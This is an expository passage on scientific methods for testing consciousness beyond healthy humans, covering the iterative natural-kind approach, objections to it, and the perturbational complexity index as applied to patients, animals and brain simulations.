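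In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues describe a method in which researchers first run several tests on people who can report their experiences, and check that the tests agree with the reports and with one another. They then apply the tests to a neighbouring group, such as unresponsive patients or infants, perhaps adding new tests that suit that group. Researchers put more trust in the tests that continue to agree and less in the others, even when testing the original group. They then repeat the process with the revised set of tests, moving to groups that are less and less like us.

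Mckilliam gives an example of how this could be applied to fish. When people consciously see a stimulus, they can override the response it primes and quickly notice when a pattern they have learned no longer holds. If fish can do both, and masking the stimulus removes both abilities, as it does in people, that would be evidence that fish process information in the way that accompanies experience in humans, without the fish having to report anything.

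Tests will sometimes disagree. Bayne and colleagues imagine a patient whose brain activity shows that they can picture something on command, but not that they can follow a story. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50% of conscious patients pass the command test and 60% pass the story test, while 1% of unconscious patients pass the command test and 5% pass the story test. If the two tests err independently, the probability of passing the first and failing the second is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, for a conscious patient, and 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.01, for an unconscious one. The mixed result favours consciousness by about 21 to 1. These figures would not apply to a chatbot, which can follow commands whether or not it is conscious. Bayne and colleagues stress that a test's false-positive rate depends on the population.

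### Objections to the method

The method starts from humans, so it may find only the human form of consciousness. In *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik accept that some such bias is inevitable. Another animal might unconsciously perform a task that people can perform only consciously. This is the problem of constants again, because the link between the task and consciousness has been observed only in humans.

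Their remedy is to combine analogy with explanation. Physicists worked out that sound travels in waves partly because it behaves like waves in water, and the analogy was useful because the shared behavior is something that waves explain. Similarly, researchers should attribute consciousness to another system only if it shares with conscious systems a structure that is known to explain, or be explained by, consciousness. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for a system without neurons, because nobody knows whether the explanation in humans involves the neurons themselves.

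Mckilliam, who is broadly sympathetic to the method, worries that consciousness may not be a single thing, as temperature is. Making information widely available in the brain, monitoring one's own mental states and combining the senses are all real processes, and each could have its own cluster of related abilities. Researchers' conclusions might then depend on where they started. Mckilliam compares this to Newton's method for solving equations, which improves a guess step by step. The equation x² = 4 has two solutions, 2 and −2. Starting from a guess of 3, the method gives 2.17, then 2.006, and gets ever closer to 2. Starting from −3, it approaches −2 just as smoothly.

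Researchers begin with different judgments about which cases are conscious. Some believe people with blindsight when they deny seeing, while the philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that these people have poor but conscious vision. Repeating the procedure might drive the two sides further apart. There could also be experiences that never become available for report. Experimenters would classify these as unconscious from the beginning, so the cluster they found would be only for reportable experience.

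Choosing the best explanation of a cluster also requires a view of what makes an explanation good. Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, argues that this contradicts the method's claimed neutrality between theories. The criticism seems fair, but it only slightly weakens the version Bayne and colleagues defend, because they openly let theoretical considerations guide the revisions.

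A more basic doubt is whether there is any cluster to find. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* argues that researchers should treat this as an open question. The background assumptions that support generalising from one human to another do not automatically extend to animals or machines, so the preprint proposes weighting evidence by how similar two systems are. Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, is more pessimistic and expects only a collection of markers, each useful over a limited range. On this view, a good marker is unique to consciousness. Photosynthesis would be a poor marker for carnations, because all the other flowers in the garden do it too, but a carnation still needs it. A collection of unique markers would likewise leave out any condition that conscious and unconscious subjects share.

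The order in which researchers move outwards also matters. Bayne and colleagues favour starting with difficult human cases, while Brown, Paul and Birch recommend animals in their reply, *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*. Researchers can check a test more reliably in unresponsive patients, because some recover and can describe what they experienced. But these patients share almost every background attribute with healthy volunteers, so even perfect results would reveal little about which of those attributes matter.

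### Measuring the echo of a magnetic pulse

The perturbational complexity index is probably the best example so far of a measure that researchers have extended from people who can report to people who can't. Casali and colleagues introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and 60 electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds. After averaging the responses to many pulses, the researchers estimate which parts of the cortex responded and when. They write this as a grid of ones and zeros and compress it like a computer file. The index is the size of the compressed grid, adjusted for how many ones and zeros it contains.

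A response scores high only if it spreads widely and differs from place to place. A response that stays in one place scores low because most of the grid is empty, and one in which the whole cortex does the same thing scores low because a repetitive pattern compresses well. One volunteer scored 0.51 when awake and 0.21 in non-REM sleep. A stronger pulse during sleep set off activity across much of the cortex but raised the score only to 0.23.

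Casali and colleagues tested 52 people in 208 sessions.

| State | People | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep or anaesthesia (from the same group) | 24 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Recovered from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost wholly paralysed) | 2 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

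The researchers also tested one person during REM sleep. That person scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking. This suggests that the index follows experience and not just wakefulness, though one case is not much evidence.

Casarotto, Comanducci, Rosanova and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then followed almost exactly the procedure that the natural-kind method recommends. They began with 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. Some had been awake, dreaming, or under ketamine, which can leave people having experiences while cut off from their surroundings. Others had been in dreamless sleep or under other anaesthetics. A cutoff of 0.31 on the index separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones without error. The researchers then applied the cutoff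 to patients who couldn't communicate. By this measure, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients were conscious, as were 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state.

The perfect score slightly overstates the cutoff's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cutoff to fit those 150 people. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, ran a more informative test by applying the same cutoff to new patients in Moscow. Of 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 scored above it. So did 4 of 11 patients who showed no behavioural sign of awareness. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the fourth's condition was unknown.

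High scores in unresponsive patients could be false alarms, or the patients could be conscious but unable to show it. The second explanation is plausible because these patients, like the original 150, have human brains, blood and living neurons, and the main relevant difference is the injury. The injury could still distort the index, so the researchers aim the pulse away from damaged tissue.

### A reading from something else

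The cutoff of 0.31 would lose much of its meaning outside humans because it depends on the strength of the pulse, the 300-millisecond window and a model of how electricity spreads through a human head. The pulse also acts mainly on the surface of the brain, as Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, so a reading reflects activity in the cortex and whatever exchanges signals with it. Systems less like the original sample differ from it in more of the attributes that were constant within it.

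| System | Constants of the human sample that no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Monkey | Size and shape of the head and brain; spoken reports to check the cutoff |
| Isolated human hemisphere | Connections to the thalamus and brainstem; any report at all |
| Crow | All of the monkey's, and the layered cortex |
| Octopus | All of the crow's, and the skull, the vertebrate brain and haemoglobin (octopus blood carries oxygen with a copper-based protein) |
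| Computer simulation of a brain | Living neurons, blood, a body and a head to put electrodes on |

A low score from an octopus would be hard to interpret. The octopus might be unconscious, or the pulse might have missed most of its neurons, which are in its arms. Researchers could design a version of the index for octopuses, but they would have no octopuses with known experiences to use in setting its cutoff.

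Researchers have already calculated complexity scores for simulated brains. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* describes computer models of the brains of healthy people and of patients. The researchers disturbed one simulated region at a time and calculated a variant of the index that uses a different scale. The average was 130 for models of healthy people, 122 for models of minimally conscious patients and 116 for models of unresponsive ones. The order is the same as in real brains, although the groups overlapped a great deal. The researchers wanted to find out why complexity falls in these patients, and hardly anyone would take the scores to mean that the models of healthy people were awake.

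The index measures how parts of a system affect one another, which belongs to the role and not to the realiser. A simulation detailed enough to reproduce the whole pattern would score as high as an awake person, whether or not consciousness also needs living neurons. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore one, so the simulation's high score would not change the odds between these two hypotheses, even if the index were never wrong about humans.
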